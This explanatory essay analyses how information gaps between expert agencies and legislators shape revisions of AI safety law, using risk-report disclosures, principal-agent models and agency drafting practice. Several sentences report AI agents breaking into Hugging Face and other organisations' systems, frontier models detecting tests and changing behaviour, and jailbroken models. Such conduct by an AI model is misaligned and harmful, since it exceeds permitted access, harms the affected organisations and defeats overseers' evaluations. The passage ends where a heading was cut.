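# Information asymmetries between expert agencies and legislators in revising AI safety law

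## What agencies know that legislators do not

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another does not know and cannot easily check. Economists developed the idea to explain markets such as used cars and insurance, and political scientists apply it to government. Elected legislators write the laws, but the people who know most about a law's subject usually work in an expert agency, a public body with specialist staff that advises on the law or applies it. Agency staff deal with the subject every working day, while a legislator votes on many bills a year and can study few of them closely.

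Artificial intelligence (AI) safety law is a recent case of this old arrangement. These laws require developers of powerful AI systems to test them, publish safety plans or report accidents. Many of the duties apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies train. In 2024, the European Union adopted its AI Act and Colorado passed a law on automated decisions. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025. Legislators began revising some of these laws before all of their duties had taken effect.

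*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the difficulty of overseeing experts to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislators could not deal with railroad rates quickly or expertly enough. Caputo calls the result a "capability-accountability trap": a government needs experts to control a complicated technology, but the more expert it becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens, faced with a technical dispute about emissions, admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

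In AI, though, agencies often rely on others for information, as legislators do. Most of the important facts start inside companies and pass through several intermediaries before reaching legislators.

### From the developer to the legislator

One finding from 2026 was that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its own research. This matters for safety law because a developer whose systems help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than regulators expect.

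Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's best estimate in the private version was slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that even this was too high, but also considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above two. The public wording was not false, but it left out this uncertainty, which someone setting a legal threshold would most want to know about. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic also withheld one incident entirely. Anthropic had its own model review the report, and that review ranked the incident among the most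 informative about the models' alignment.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had a small team spend eleven weeks between August and October reviewing Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated R&D. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about fifteen employees. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one early indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the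 July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers. This is a serious concern, since faster competitors are a safety risk, but outsiders cannot check whether it justifies every redaction. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Such rights vary between engagements. For a lighter review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section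 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it redacted nothing.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date Anthropic's report applied to. By then, according to METR's list of updates, the evaluators had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The public cannot tell how much of this evidence reached the US government, because the government has not published the terms on which it tests frontier models. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By early November the administration was refusing to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it had reached with a nonprofit after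 a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A member of Congress who followed the story in the press read that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) put it. That wording leaves out much of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary research work. Lorica, who reports these limits, still considers the central finding significant, and METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it. The press summary was therefore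 fair, but without these details it was of little use for drafting legislation.

Other facts reach legislators without passing through an agency. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. That month Anthropic and OpenAI briefed House committee staff in separate classified sessions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On 7 and 8 May Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Less than a week later it gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing with a live demonstration, so agency officials and legislators heard from the same company within days of each other. The committee's senior Democrat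 and the chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee both missed that session, and the subcommittee's senior Democrat was due to get a summary from staff, as CyberScoop reported in *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*.

Congress can also call witnesses in public. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Information about incidents can reach Congress late, just as estimates can. Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had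 hacked three real organisations, in one case as early as April. Members of Congress asked the company for a detailed account in an oversight letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"Information" covers several different things in these exchanges, and agencies do not hold all of them equally.

Agencies learn how AI models behave mainly from developers. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it appears to have acted on a warning from Amazon, which had told officials that its researchers might have found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was, and House members then wrote to the administration to demand an explanation, according to press coverage reproduced by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Agencies also learn from evaluators. METR says on its website that it gives technical assistance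 to the EU AI Office, which applies the AI Act to general-purpose models, and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. Some agencies produce technical knowledge of their own. In April 2026, Department of Homeland Security researchers and the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed session where the researchers let House members try "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been bypassed.

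An agency's clearest advantage over legislators is its knowledge of how the law works in practice. The office that receives incident reports knows how many arrive, how late they come, which ones contain nothing useful, and which phrases in the statute companies' lawyers interpret in opposite ways. Legislators learn these things from annual reports, hearings and complaints. Companies know what compliance costs them and have a strong incentive to tell both the agency and the legislature. Agencies still have little of this experience with AI, because duties on general-purpose models have applied in the EU only since August 2025 and California's frontier law took effect in January 2026.

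Knowing what a change of wording would do requires the other two kinds of knowledge and also legal skill. A bill might impose new duties on any developer whose research AI has made twice as fast. Agency lawyers can predict whether a court would enforce that wording. But whether it covers Anthropic depends on the choice of benchmarks, since the same evidence gives figures above and below two, and most of the best evidence is confidential. Even a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, depends on information the developer holds. An agency knows how much computation a developer used only if the law makes the developer report it. A legislator who wants to raise or lower the threshold has to ask the developer or the agency which models the change would exempt or cover.

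Legislators have their own knowledge of what voters will accept and what can win a majority. An agency that proposes a technically better clause may misjudge both.

### How a law is revised

A law can change by several routes, and the moment at which expert advice enters differs from one to the next.

An amending bill changes an existing statute and passes through the same stages as any other bill. It often consists of instructions to strike certain words and insert others, so readers must compare it with the statute to see its effect. Committee amendments change a bill that is still before the legislature. Members propose them at a committee meeting, called a markup in the US Congress, and may have little time to ask anyone what the new words would do.

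An EU omnibus amends several laws at once, so a change to AI rules may be bundled with changes to data protection or product safety and come before legislators whose expertise lies elsewhere. In New York, a chapter amendment is a follow-up law containing changes that the governor and legislature agreed on when the governor signed the original bill. They negotiate these changes mostly in private, after both chambers have voted, and the governor can draw on the state's agencies while negotiating.

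A legislature can also give an agency power to fill in a law's details. The agency can then change the law's practical content by making or revising rules, without the legislature amending the statute. In the United States, agencies normally do this through rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a binding regulation. The closest EU equivalent is the delegated act, a binding measure that the European Commission uses to supplement or amend parts of a law and that Parliament or the Council can block.

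American agencies can be slow to revise their rules, although people often recommend agency rules for fast-moving subjects on the theory that an agency can act faster than a legislature. Caputo cites the revision of the federal standard for fine-particle air pollution, which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble for the final rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies increasingly avoid this rulemaking procedure and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for legislators and the public to see.

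A provision can have one of five outcomes, whatever the route. A hypothetical provision requires a developer that trains a model above a compute threshold to report every serious safety incident to an agency within 72 hours.

| Outcome | What happens to the provision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The revision leaves its substance alone. | Developers still report every serious incident within 72 hours. |
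| Narrowed | It survives but covers fewer parties, cases or dates, or demands less. | Developers report only incidents that injure someone. |
| Handed to an agency | The duty stays in outline, and an agency settles a point that the statute used to settle. | Developers report "serious incidents", as the agency defines them. |
| Deleted | It leaves the law and nothing takes its place. | Developers no longer report incidents. |
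| Added | The law gains a duty or power that it lacked. | Developers must also hire an outside evaluator each year. |

Real revisions combine these changes. Postponing a start date narrows a duty, because the duty survives but applies for a shorter time. Letting an agency define a term can also narrow the duty later, if the agency chooses a tight definition. Lawyers call this transfer of power "delegation" and the range of choices the statute leaves to the agency "discretion."

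The final text of a revised law does not show why legislators changed it. They might limit the reporting duty to injuries because an agency showed them that it was receiving more trivial reports than it could handle, because companies objected to the cost, or because a governor threatened a veto. Distinguishing these causes requires the drafts, the advice and the dates, and the advice is often confidential.

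### Why AI makes the gap wider

Agencies know things that legislators do not partly because they see confidential evidence and partly because AI models change quickly. A rule that takes three years to revise would be several generations of models out of date, and a report that takes sixteen weeks to reach the public describes models that newer ones have already replaced.

Governments also have few people who can read the evidence. The US testing centre recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) describes departures and a long vacancy at the top. METR, a private evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million in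 six months, according to its funding update. The comparison is rough, since donors may pay over several years, but an evaluator that can raise such sums can also hire the specialists agencies need. The shortage extends beyond AI. According to Caputo, the federal government has ordered large staff reductions since February 2025 and has moved to make some career officials easier to dismiss, while agencies adopt AI for their own work.

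Rost (2026) hypothesizes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full disclosure would not close the gap. Oversight assumes that the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. A court could examine a simple sentencing tool once its owner gave up the trade secret, but recent frontier models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even complete access to a model may not show how it will act in use. Rost rated six governance arrangements by himself, and the ones that dealt with the most capable systems were also among the weakest in design, so the weakness may come from the institutions rather than the technology.

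Dickinson argues that because legislatures and agencies know too little about AI, legislatures should legislate less and leave AI to courts applying general law. Courts do have one advantage, since a party to a lawsuit can compel a developer to produce documents. But a judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care depends on the same company files and few experts as legislatures and agencies do, and usually sees them only after someone has been harmed.

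Some legislators have responded by looking for more sources of information. On 19 November 2026, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus plans to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief members, which would at least let them hear both the developer's account and the evaluator's.

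## When a legislature gains by trusting a better-informed agency

A legislature does not always gain by letting a better-informed agency decide. The decision will draw on the agency's knowledge, but it will also reflect the agency's goals, which may differ from the legislature's. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s with small mathematical models, most of which share a core that requires little more than arithmetic.

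### The model

Suppose a legislature is deciding how strict to make a testing requirement for AI developers. It chooses a strictness, p, but cannot be sure how the law will work in practice. The outcome is x = p + w, where the shock w is equally likely to take any value between −R and R. If w is positive, the requirement turns out stricter than legislators expected, perhaps because it covers more models than they thought. A larger R means the legislature is more uncertain about the outcome.

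The legislature wants the outcome 0. The agency knows w and wants the outcome b, where a positive b means it prefers a stricter law. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Both sides know b and R.

*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) uses almost the same set-up for a legislative committee that studies a subject and reports to the full chamber. The example here replaces the committee with an agency and sets R = 1 and b = 0.3. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of b to R affects which arrangement is best.

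### Four ways to decide

A legislature that acts without knowing w does best to choose p = 0, the middle of the range. The outcome is then w, and the average of w² is R²/3, or 0.333 when R = 1.

Under full delegation, the agency sets p = b − w, which cancels the shock and produces the outcome it wants. The legislature's loss is b², or 0.09, however large R is. Full delegation is therefore better for the legislature than setting policy without knowing the shock whenever b is less than about 0.58 times R.

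The legislature could also ask the agency for advice and keep the decision, but it cannot take the advice at face value. An agency that wants a stricter law gains by understating w, because the legislature would respond by writing a stricter text. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) shows that when the decision-maker allows for this, the adviser in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value.

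With R = 1 and b = 0.3, the agency's advice can distinguish at most two intervals of w. The agency reports whether w is above 0.6. If it is, which happens 20% of the time, the legislature sets p = −0.8, the best response to an average shock of 0.8. Otherwise it sets p = 0.2. At exactly w = 0.6, the two policies give outcomes of −0.2 and 0.8. Both are equally far from the agency's target of 0.3, so the agency has no reason to shift the boundary. The average loss is 0.013 in the narrow interval and 0.213 in the wide one, or 0.173 overall. The formula that Gilligan and Krehbiel derived for informed committees gives the same number.

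An agency's advice is precise when it goes against the agency's interest. If an agency is known to favour strict rules, legislators can believe its warning that a duty is far too strict, but they learn much less from its report that the duty is fine.

The fourth arrangement is delegation with a ceiling, in which the legislature lets the agency choose any strictness up to a cap. The best cap is R − b, here 0.7. The agency would like to exceed it only when w is below −0.4, which happens 30% of the time. In those cases the outcomes are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.3, so their average is the legislature's ideal and its average loss is 0.03. In the other 70% the agency gets its preferred outcome of 0.3, and the legislature's loss is 0.09. The legislature's expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.072. A higher cap would make the capped outcomes too strict on average, and a lower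 one would make them too lax. AI legislation in the US Congress contains a one-way limit of this kind on an agency's power over a threshold.

| How the legislature decides | Its loss | R = 1 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts blind | R²/3 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Takes advice and decides itself | R²/12 + b² with two messages | 0.173 | 0.083 (advice has no effect) |
| Delegates fully | b² | 0.090 | 0.090 |
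| Delegates with the best ceiling | b² − 2b³/(3R) | 0.072 | 0.054 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares delegation with advice in general terms and finds that a principal, the party with the right to decide, prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, the legislature's expected loss is R²/12 higher with two-message advice than with full delegation. Finer advice, which is possible only when b is smaller, also leads to a higher loss than delegation. In this model, then, the legislature does better to delegate whenever advice would have any effect.

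Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Gilligan and Krehbiel's results show how large the harm can be. Suppose the agency proposes a text and the legislature must either accept it or keep the existing law, which sits at p = 0. With R = 1 and b = 0.3, the legislature's loss is 0.162, slightly lower than with advice but much higher than with full delegation. The agency still gets an outcome of 0.3 on average, and some of its knowledge goes unused because it must word its proposals to avoid rejection. A cap that the legislature sets in advance works much better than a veto, although legislators may find the veto more reassuring.

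### What better staff would change

Legislators can also reduce R by hiring their own specialists. Halving R to 0.5 cuts the loss from acting without the agency's information to a quarter of its earlier value, 0.083, which is slightly less than the loss from full delegation, still 0.09. The agency's advice becomes useless, because the boundary between its two messages would fall at 0.6, outside the range of possible shocks.

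Delegation with a cap still gives the best result, at 0.054. The best cap drops from 0.7 to 0.2 and constrains the agency 60% of the time instead of 30%. A better-informed legislature should therefore set tighter limits but still delegate. With the right cap, delegating is better than acting without the agency's information for any b smaller than R.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied this reasoning to the US Congress in the 1990s. According to Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, Epstein and O'Halloran explained why legislators limit agencies more under divided government, when one party holds the legislature and another the executive. In the model, b is larger under divided government.

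### Why an agency would bother to learn

So far the agency has known w from the start. Real agencies have to put salaries, equipment and time into building expertise, and the legislature's choice of arrangement affects whether they think this is worthwhile. Sean Gailmard and John Patty, who study the American civil service, argue that officials build expertise only if they expect to have the discretion to use it.

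In the example with R = 1, an agency that can only advise gains 0.16 from learning w, compared with 0.297 under the best ceiling and 0.333 under full delegation. If expertise costs 0.2, an advisory agency will stay ignorant, even though learning would have been worth 0.16 each to the agency and the legislature, or 0.32 in total. Gilligan and Krehbiel found the same problem in committees, which bear the whole cost of studying a subject but share the benefit. They used it to explain why a chamber would limit its own right to amend a committee's bill, since giving up some control gives the committee a reason to learn.

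Better legislative staff makes the problem worse. With R = 0.5 and the tight cap of 0.2, the agency gains only 0.021 from learning w, so it would not learn w if doing so reduced its payoff by even 0.05. An uninformed agency that still prefers strict rules would choose the cap, and the legislature would lose 0.123, more than if it had acted without knowing w. Raising the cap to about 0.34 would again give the agency enough reason to acquire expertise and would reduce the legislature's loss to 0.059. To get an agency to become expert, a legislature has to give it somewhat more discretion than it would give one that was already expert.

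Gilligan and Krehbiel describe how the House of Representatives dealt with this in the 1970s, after several sessions had ended without an energy law. It set up a special energy committee with extra staff, which made expertise easier to acquire, and more moderate members, which brought the committee's preferences closer to those of the full House. Legislators who design an AI agency can do the same through its budget and appointments.

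Deimen and Szalay (2017), by contrast, find that when an expert chooses what to learn about, taking its advice is sometimes better than delegating the decision to it. An expert who makes the decision studies what is useful for its own purposes, but one who must persuade someone else sometimes has reason to gather information that is equally useful to both. For instance, an AI agency that writes its own rules might study how to enforce them, while one that had to convince a parliament might study whether the rules reduce accidents.

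If legislators can revise the law after the agency acts, the agency's choice can reveal what it knows. If an agency with full discretion sets strictness at 0.5, legislators who know it aims for 0.3 can work out that w is −0.2. They can then amend the law to set strictness at 0.2 and get exactly the outcome they want. An agency that expects this has less reason to learn anything, or to act openly on what it has learned.

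In Steven Callander's *A Theory of Policy Expertise* (2008), the effects of one policy give only a rough idea of the effects of others, so legislators learn little about the alternatives from a single recommendation. The expert therefore keeps its advantage even after legislators have seen its advice, and amending its proposal is riskier than the simple model implies. AI rules seem closer to this case. An agency that recommends a particular compute threshold shows legislators that it expects that number to work, but they cannot easily infer what would happen at half or double the number.

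### Evidence from state laws

To test such theories, researchers need many legislatures writing laws on the same subject at about the same time. This happened in the mid-1990s, when rising costs and looser federal rules pushed every US state to legislate on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes that federal and state governments run together. John Huber and Charles Shipan (2002) examined all the bills affecting Medicaid recipients that states enacted over two years, in *The Design of Laws across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?*.

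The article with Pfahler measures how tightly state legislatures controlled their agencies by counting the new words in the Medicaid laws they enacted in 1995 and 1996, on the reasoning that longer laws leave agencies fewer choices. An Alaska bill of about 600 words required the health department to design at least two pilot projects for managed care. A Massachusetts bill with a similar aim took more than 3,000 words and specified who had to enrol, how, and where clinics should be. State totals ranged from 216 new words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California.

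The main analysis covers 38 states outside the South. It uses legislators' pay to measure legislative capacity, meaning the resources a legislature has for finding things out itself, because better-paid legislators stay longer and need no second job. When one party controlled both chambers and the other held the governorship, the legislature wrote more detailed laws than under one-party government, but only if it paid its members more than $11,046 a year, as 29 of the 48 states in the full sample did. At $30,000, the laws were an estimated 42,600 words longer. When each party controlled one chamber, the extra detail appeared only above $39,254, which six states exceeded.

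Some states let legislators veto an agency's rules. In those states, united legislatures facing a governor of the other party wrote about 25,500 fewer words, apparently because they had less need to prevent bad rules in advance when they could stop them later. This is in tension with Dessein's finding that vetoes usually hurt the principal, though a legislature may use a veto because it is easy to write rather than because it gives better results.

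These findings fit the model in that conflict with the agency leads to tighter laws, and capacity matters mainly when there is conflict. If b is 0, a legislature loses nothing by delegating fully and has no use for its own experts. *The Design of Laws across Parliamentary Systems* (Huber and Shipan 2002) then applied the theory to 19 parliamentary democracies. It had to use a different measure of discretion because no single issue had forced all of those countries to legislate at once.

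The evidence about information itself is weaker. The theory predicts that more expert agencies receive more discretion, but Huber and colleagues found no effect of agency professionalism, measured by either the agency head's pay or average staff pay, a result they called somewhat surprising. Their design also holds the subject constant across states, so it cannot show whether legislators delegate more on subjects they understand less. When they added the Southern states and estimated effects there separately, they found no support for the theory in those states, perhaps because Southern Democrats and Republicans differed less on policy.

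Word counts are also a rough measure. California's total is high partly because it passes many laws about individual counties, which have little to do with controlling agencies. Excluding California did not change which effects were significant, but the same problem may arise with AI laws, which can be long because they cover many kinds of system.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single agency whose aims everyone knows. In practice, several bodies often share responsibility for an AI law, and legislators may misjudge what any of them wants. Suppose legislators expect a strict agency and set the cap at 0.7, but the agency is lenient, with b = −0.3. The agency never wants to go above 0.7, so the legislature needed a floor instead. The cap has no effect, and the legislature's loss returns to 0.09. A change of government can make a strict agency lenient under the same statute,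 so a cap or a floor alone may suit one administration and be useless under the next.

The model also leaves out companies, a serious omission for AI. An agency that depends on developers' evidence may still be uncertain about w, and the legislature's expected loss from full delegation is then b² plus the agency's remaining average squared error. With R = 1 and b = 0.3, the agency must remove at least 27% of the uncertainty for full delegation to beat legislating without knowing w. With R = 0.5, full delegation is worse even if the agency knows w exactly.

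Few legislators would let a developer set its own testing requirements, because the developer's aims differ too much from theirs. Dessein identified cases where a principal does best by giving control to an intermediary. An agency that understands developers but doesn't share their interests could be that intermediary, though its effectiveness would depend on its power to make developers disclose what they know.

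Companies also advise legislators directly, usually in favour of looser rules. Their advice should be most believable when it goes against their interest, as when a developer says a duty is too weak to catch a real danger. A legislature that listens to both a strict agency and a reluctant industry may learn more than it would from either alone, provided the agency has evidence that did not come from the developers.

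### Telling information from its rivals

If legislators revise an AI law because an agency has taught them something, the changes should be concentrated in the parts with the most technical uncertainty. These are likely to include definitions, test methods, reporting formats and compute thresholds. The size of a fine is less likely to change, because legislators need less expert help to decide how severe to be. Where they delegate technical details to the agency, they should also set limits on how far it can go in the direction it is known to prefer.

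The direction of the changes also helps show whether new information caused them. In the model, the shock averages zero, so new information loosens some rules and tightens others. If the legislators' first draft was a fair guess, they should therefore find, across many provisions, that some were too weak. New information could still lead to a revision that only loosens the law, particularly if its drafters had been too cautious, but that explanation needs other evidence.

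Timing also helps identify an information effect, which should follow an agency report, a set of incident data or a failed attempt to apply the rule. A memo written before the amendment that describes the specific problem the amendment solves is much better evidence than a general statement that a law was "unworkable".

Industry opposition should leave a different pattern. Companies care most about provisions that cost them money or expose them to lawsuits, whether or not those provisions are technically difficult. Their influence would mostly weaken the law, through later deadlines, smaller penalties, higher thresholds and deleted liability clauses, with wording close to what they had proposed. But companies may be right about costs, so a change they asked for can also reflect better information. The best test is whether an agency or an independent evaluator checked the claim before legislators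 acted on it.

When litigation prompts a revision, the provisions that change should be those easiest to challenge in court, even if they are technically simple. In the United States these include duties that compel companies to publish statements, which may conflict with free-speech rights, and state rules that may conflict with federal law. The change should come soon after a lawsuit, a ruling or a credible threat, and its wording should follow the legal objection. A legislature that narrows a disclosure duty the month after a judge blocks a similar one probably did not need an agency's technical advice to make the change.

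Signs of bargaining with the executive should appear around a signature or a veto. The governor or president would press hardest on provisions that affect executive power, budgets or relations with major employers, and the final text might include a concession on one subject in exchange for a gain on an unrelated one. Here too the causes can overlap, because a governor may be passing on a state agency's advice. An agency analysis would support that explanation if it was written before the governor's demand, but one written afterwards may only be a justification for the demand.

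Delegating a provision to an agency is the hardest outcome to interpret, because legislators delegate what they can't agree on as well as what they don't understand. In the Medicaid study, divided legislatures wrote less detailed laws than united ones facing the same kind of opposition from the governor, which suggests that deadlock alone can produce vague laws. If deadlock is the cause, the vague wording should appear in the most contested provisions, even simple ones, and legislators are unlikely to have agreed on a cap or a floor. Delegation caused by ignorance should instead involve technical points that nobody was fighting over.

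## How agencies help write the bills they will administer

In the US Congress, agencies often help write bills, whereas in the simple model of advice an agency only sends the legislature a message and the legislature then writes the law. Through technical drafting assistance, agency staff help legislators' staff with the wording of a bill, usually in confidence and without taking an official position. *Legislating in the Shadows* (Walker 2017) describes the practice, drawing on interviews at about twenty federal agencies.

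### From request to redline

The process usually starts when a congressional staffer, more often from a committee than a member's office, drafts bill text and sends it to the agency that would administer it. The staffer explains what the bill should achieve and asks for comments. In most cases no member has introduced the bill yet, and sometimes the staffer's boss has not seen it. Occasionally the staffer sends only a list of specifications and the agency writes the first draft.

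The request normally goes to the agency's legislative affairs office, which manages relations with Congress and is usually led by political appointees. That office passes it to the staff who run the relevant programme and to lawyers who specialise in drafting. When they disagree, the legislative affairs office has to settle on one answer, and the agency's general counsel usually clears it, according to *Reading the TA leaves* (Patarino, Apter and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

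Suppose a bill requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The agency might send back a redline, a copy of the text with its suggested changes marked. It could point out that another statute already requires some of these reports. It could also suggest starting the 72 hours when the developer discovers the incident, and replacing the bill's definition of "serious" with a power for the agency to define the word later. The staffer decides which changes to accept, and the two sides often keep exchanging drafts as the bill moves through Congress.

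Both sides expect confidentiality. Most agencies will not tell other congressional offices that they have helped, and their comments typically carry a disclaimer that the comments do not represent the agency's views. Once a member introduces the bill, the agency's wording looks like the member's own, and no public record shows where it came from.

### Official positions need clearance

Before an agency sends Congress a proposed bill or its views on a pending one, it must submit them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Under OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (1979), OMB consults the other agencies affected and checks the document against the president's policies. Agencies should allow at least five working days for testimony or a written report, and a complex bill can take months. If OMB advises that an agency's proposed bill conflicts with the president's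 programme, the agency may not send it to Congress. An agency commenting on a pending bill can keep its view if OMB disagrees, but it must include OMB's advice in its report.

The circular exempts bills that an agency drafts as a service for a committee or member, as long as the agency states that the work does not commit it or the administration to a position. The agency must still tell OMB about the request and send it a copy of the draft. Walker found that agencies generally do not do this and that OMB does not ask them to.

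Technical help is hard to separate from a policy view in practice. One official told Walker that the distinction was "a smell test". Every agency that answered his follow-up survey agreed, at least somewhat, that congressional staffers often really want to know the agency's position. Shobe interviewed 54 agency staff for *Agencies as Legislators* (2017), and one said they "pick up the phone" to offer a policy view without going through layers of approval.

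Since 2025 the administration has tightened control over these contacts. That March, OMB's director reminded agencies that clearance covers any message conveying views on legislation, including informal talking points (Vought (2025), in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*). The memo refers agencies to the circular but does not mention the exemption for drafting help, so a cautious official might now seek clearance for comments they would once have sent straight to a staffer. In an October memo, the Department of War (2025), the renamed Department of Defense, ordered its staff to send all drafting and technical assistance through one central office. CBS News reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the order signalled an intent to restrict the committee's access to detailed information.

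### What agency staff report

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, commissioned Walker's study. He conducted more than sixty hours of interviews, and ten agencies agreed to take part on the record, including the Department of Commerce, which houses the federal AI testing centre. The participating agencies then answered an anonymous survey of forty questions. The percentages he reports are all multiples of ten, which suggests that ten agencies replied and that "60%" means six of them.

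The officials agreed that they comment on many more bills from Congress than they propose. They believed their agencies had assisted with nearly all the enacted laws that directly affected those agencies, but they were less sure about laws with indirect effects. That uncertainty matters for AI because a bill on frontier models may affect several agencies without being central to the work of any.

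Agencies answer almost every request for help with a bill, whichever party it comes from and however unlikely the bill is to pass. Officials wanted to stay on good terms with Congress, to teach staffers the existing law and to keep bills from accidentally disrupting it. One official also called the requests "a very good source of intelligence" about what Congress was planning. Agencies tend to put more effort into requests from the committees that oversee them.

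Shobe's interviewees came from 25 departments and independent agencies. Nearly all (96%) said Congress always or often accepts their technical comments, and about two-thirds said their agency has some part in every law enacted in its field. But 52% said their dealings with staff from the party opposing the president were often or always different. One said the department would not repair a bill it hated, because it thought the bill could not be fixed.

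Agencies have more influence early in the legislative process. Six of the ten agencies in Walker's survey said it often matters whether they comment before a member introduces the bill. One of Shobe's interviewees said that after a committee has marked up a bill, an agency has to push hard because nobody wants to hear about new problems. Legislators who amend an AI bill late may therefore get the least advice on technical questions, even if the amendment is the most technical part of the bill.

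Walker acknowledges a weakness in these findings. Agency staff were judging their own influence, and he did not survey the congressional staff who received their advice. He also did not examine the advice itself, because the exchanges are confidential.

### How the process works in 2026

For the Niskanen Center study, Patarino and colleagues surveyed current and former staff of both branches, interviewed fifteen people who had worked on technical assistance, and convened a working group. They aimed to map the process and start a discussion, not to measure how common each practice is. Interviewees said an answer usually takes three weeks to three months, although an agency can reply to an urgent request in days. When a bill affects several agencies, OMB may step in to reconcile their views, which can add weeks, so some agencies are reluctant to involve it.

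The same study found that agency staff can generally comment on a bill but do not edit its text unless Congress clearly asks them to. In Walker's survey, however, eight of ten agencies said they usually or often returned a redline. Staffers may have been asking for redlines, or agencies may have become more cautious since the survey. Either way, an inexperienced staffer may miss the most useful kind of help, since seven of the ten agencies also thought the format usually or often affected whether Congress took their advice. The Niskanen Center's *Checklist for Technical Assistance* advises staffers to request redlines explicitly, say which parts of the bill they will not change, and name the expert they want to hear from.

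Staffers also have trouble telling what kind of advice they have received. A comment that a 72-hour reporting deadline is "unworkable" might mean that the agency has too few people to read the reports, that the deadline will not produce useful information, or that the administration opposes the reporting duty. Patarino and colleagues describe one agency that marks legal comments in purple and policy comments in red. Another sends a cover sheet explaining how it understood the bill's goal and the reasons for its advice. These methods help the staffer who requested the advice, but the public still does not see it.

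Staff shortages make all of this harder. The executive branch has about 120 times as many staff as the legislative branch, and staff in members' personal offices stay for an average of three years. In the agencies, only a few people may be able to answer a technical question, and they have other work. Interviewees suggested that more agency staff should work temporarily in Congress as "detailees". Walker notes that more than 200 did so in the 2013–2014 Congress, paid by their own agencies.

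### State agencies that request bills

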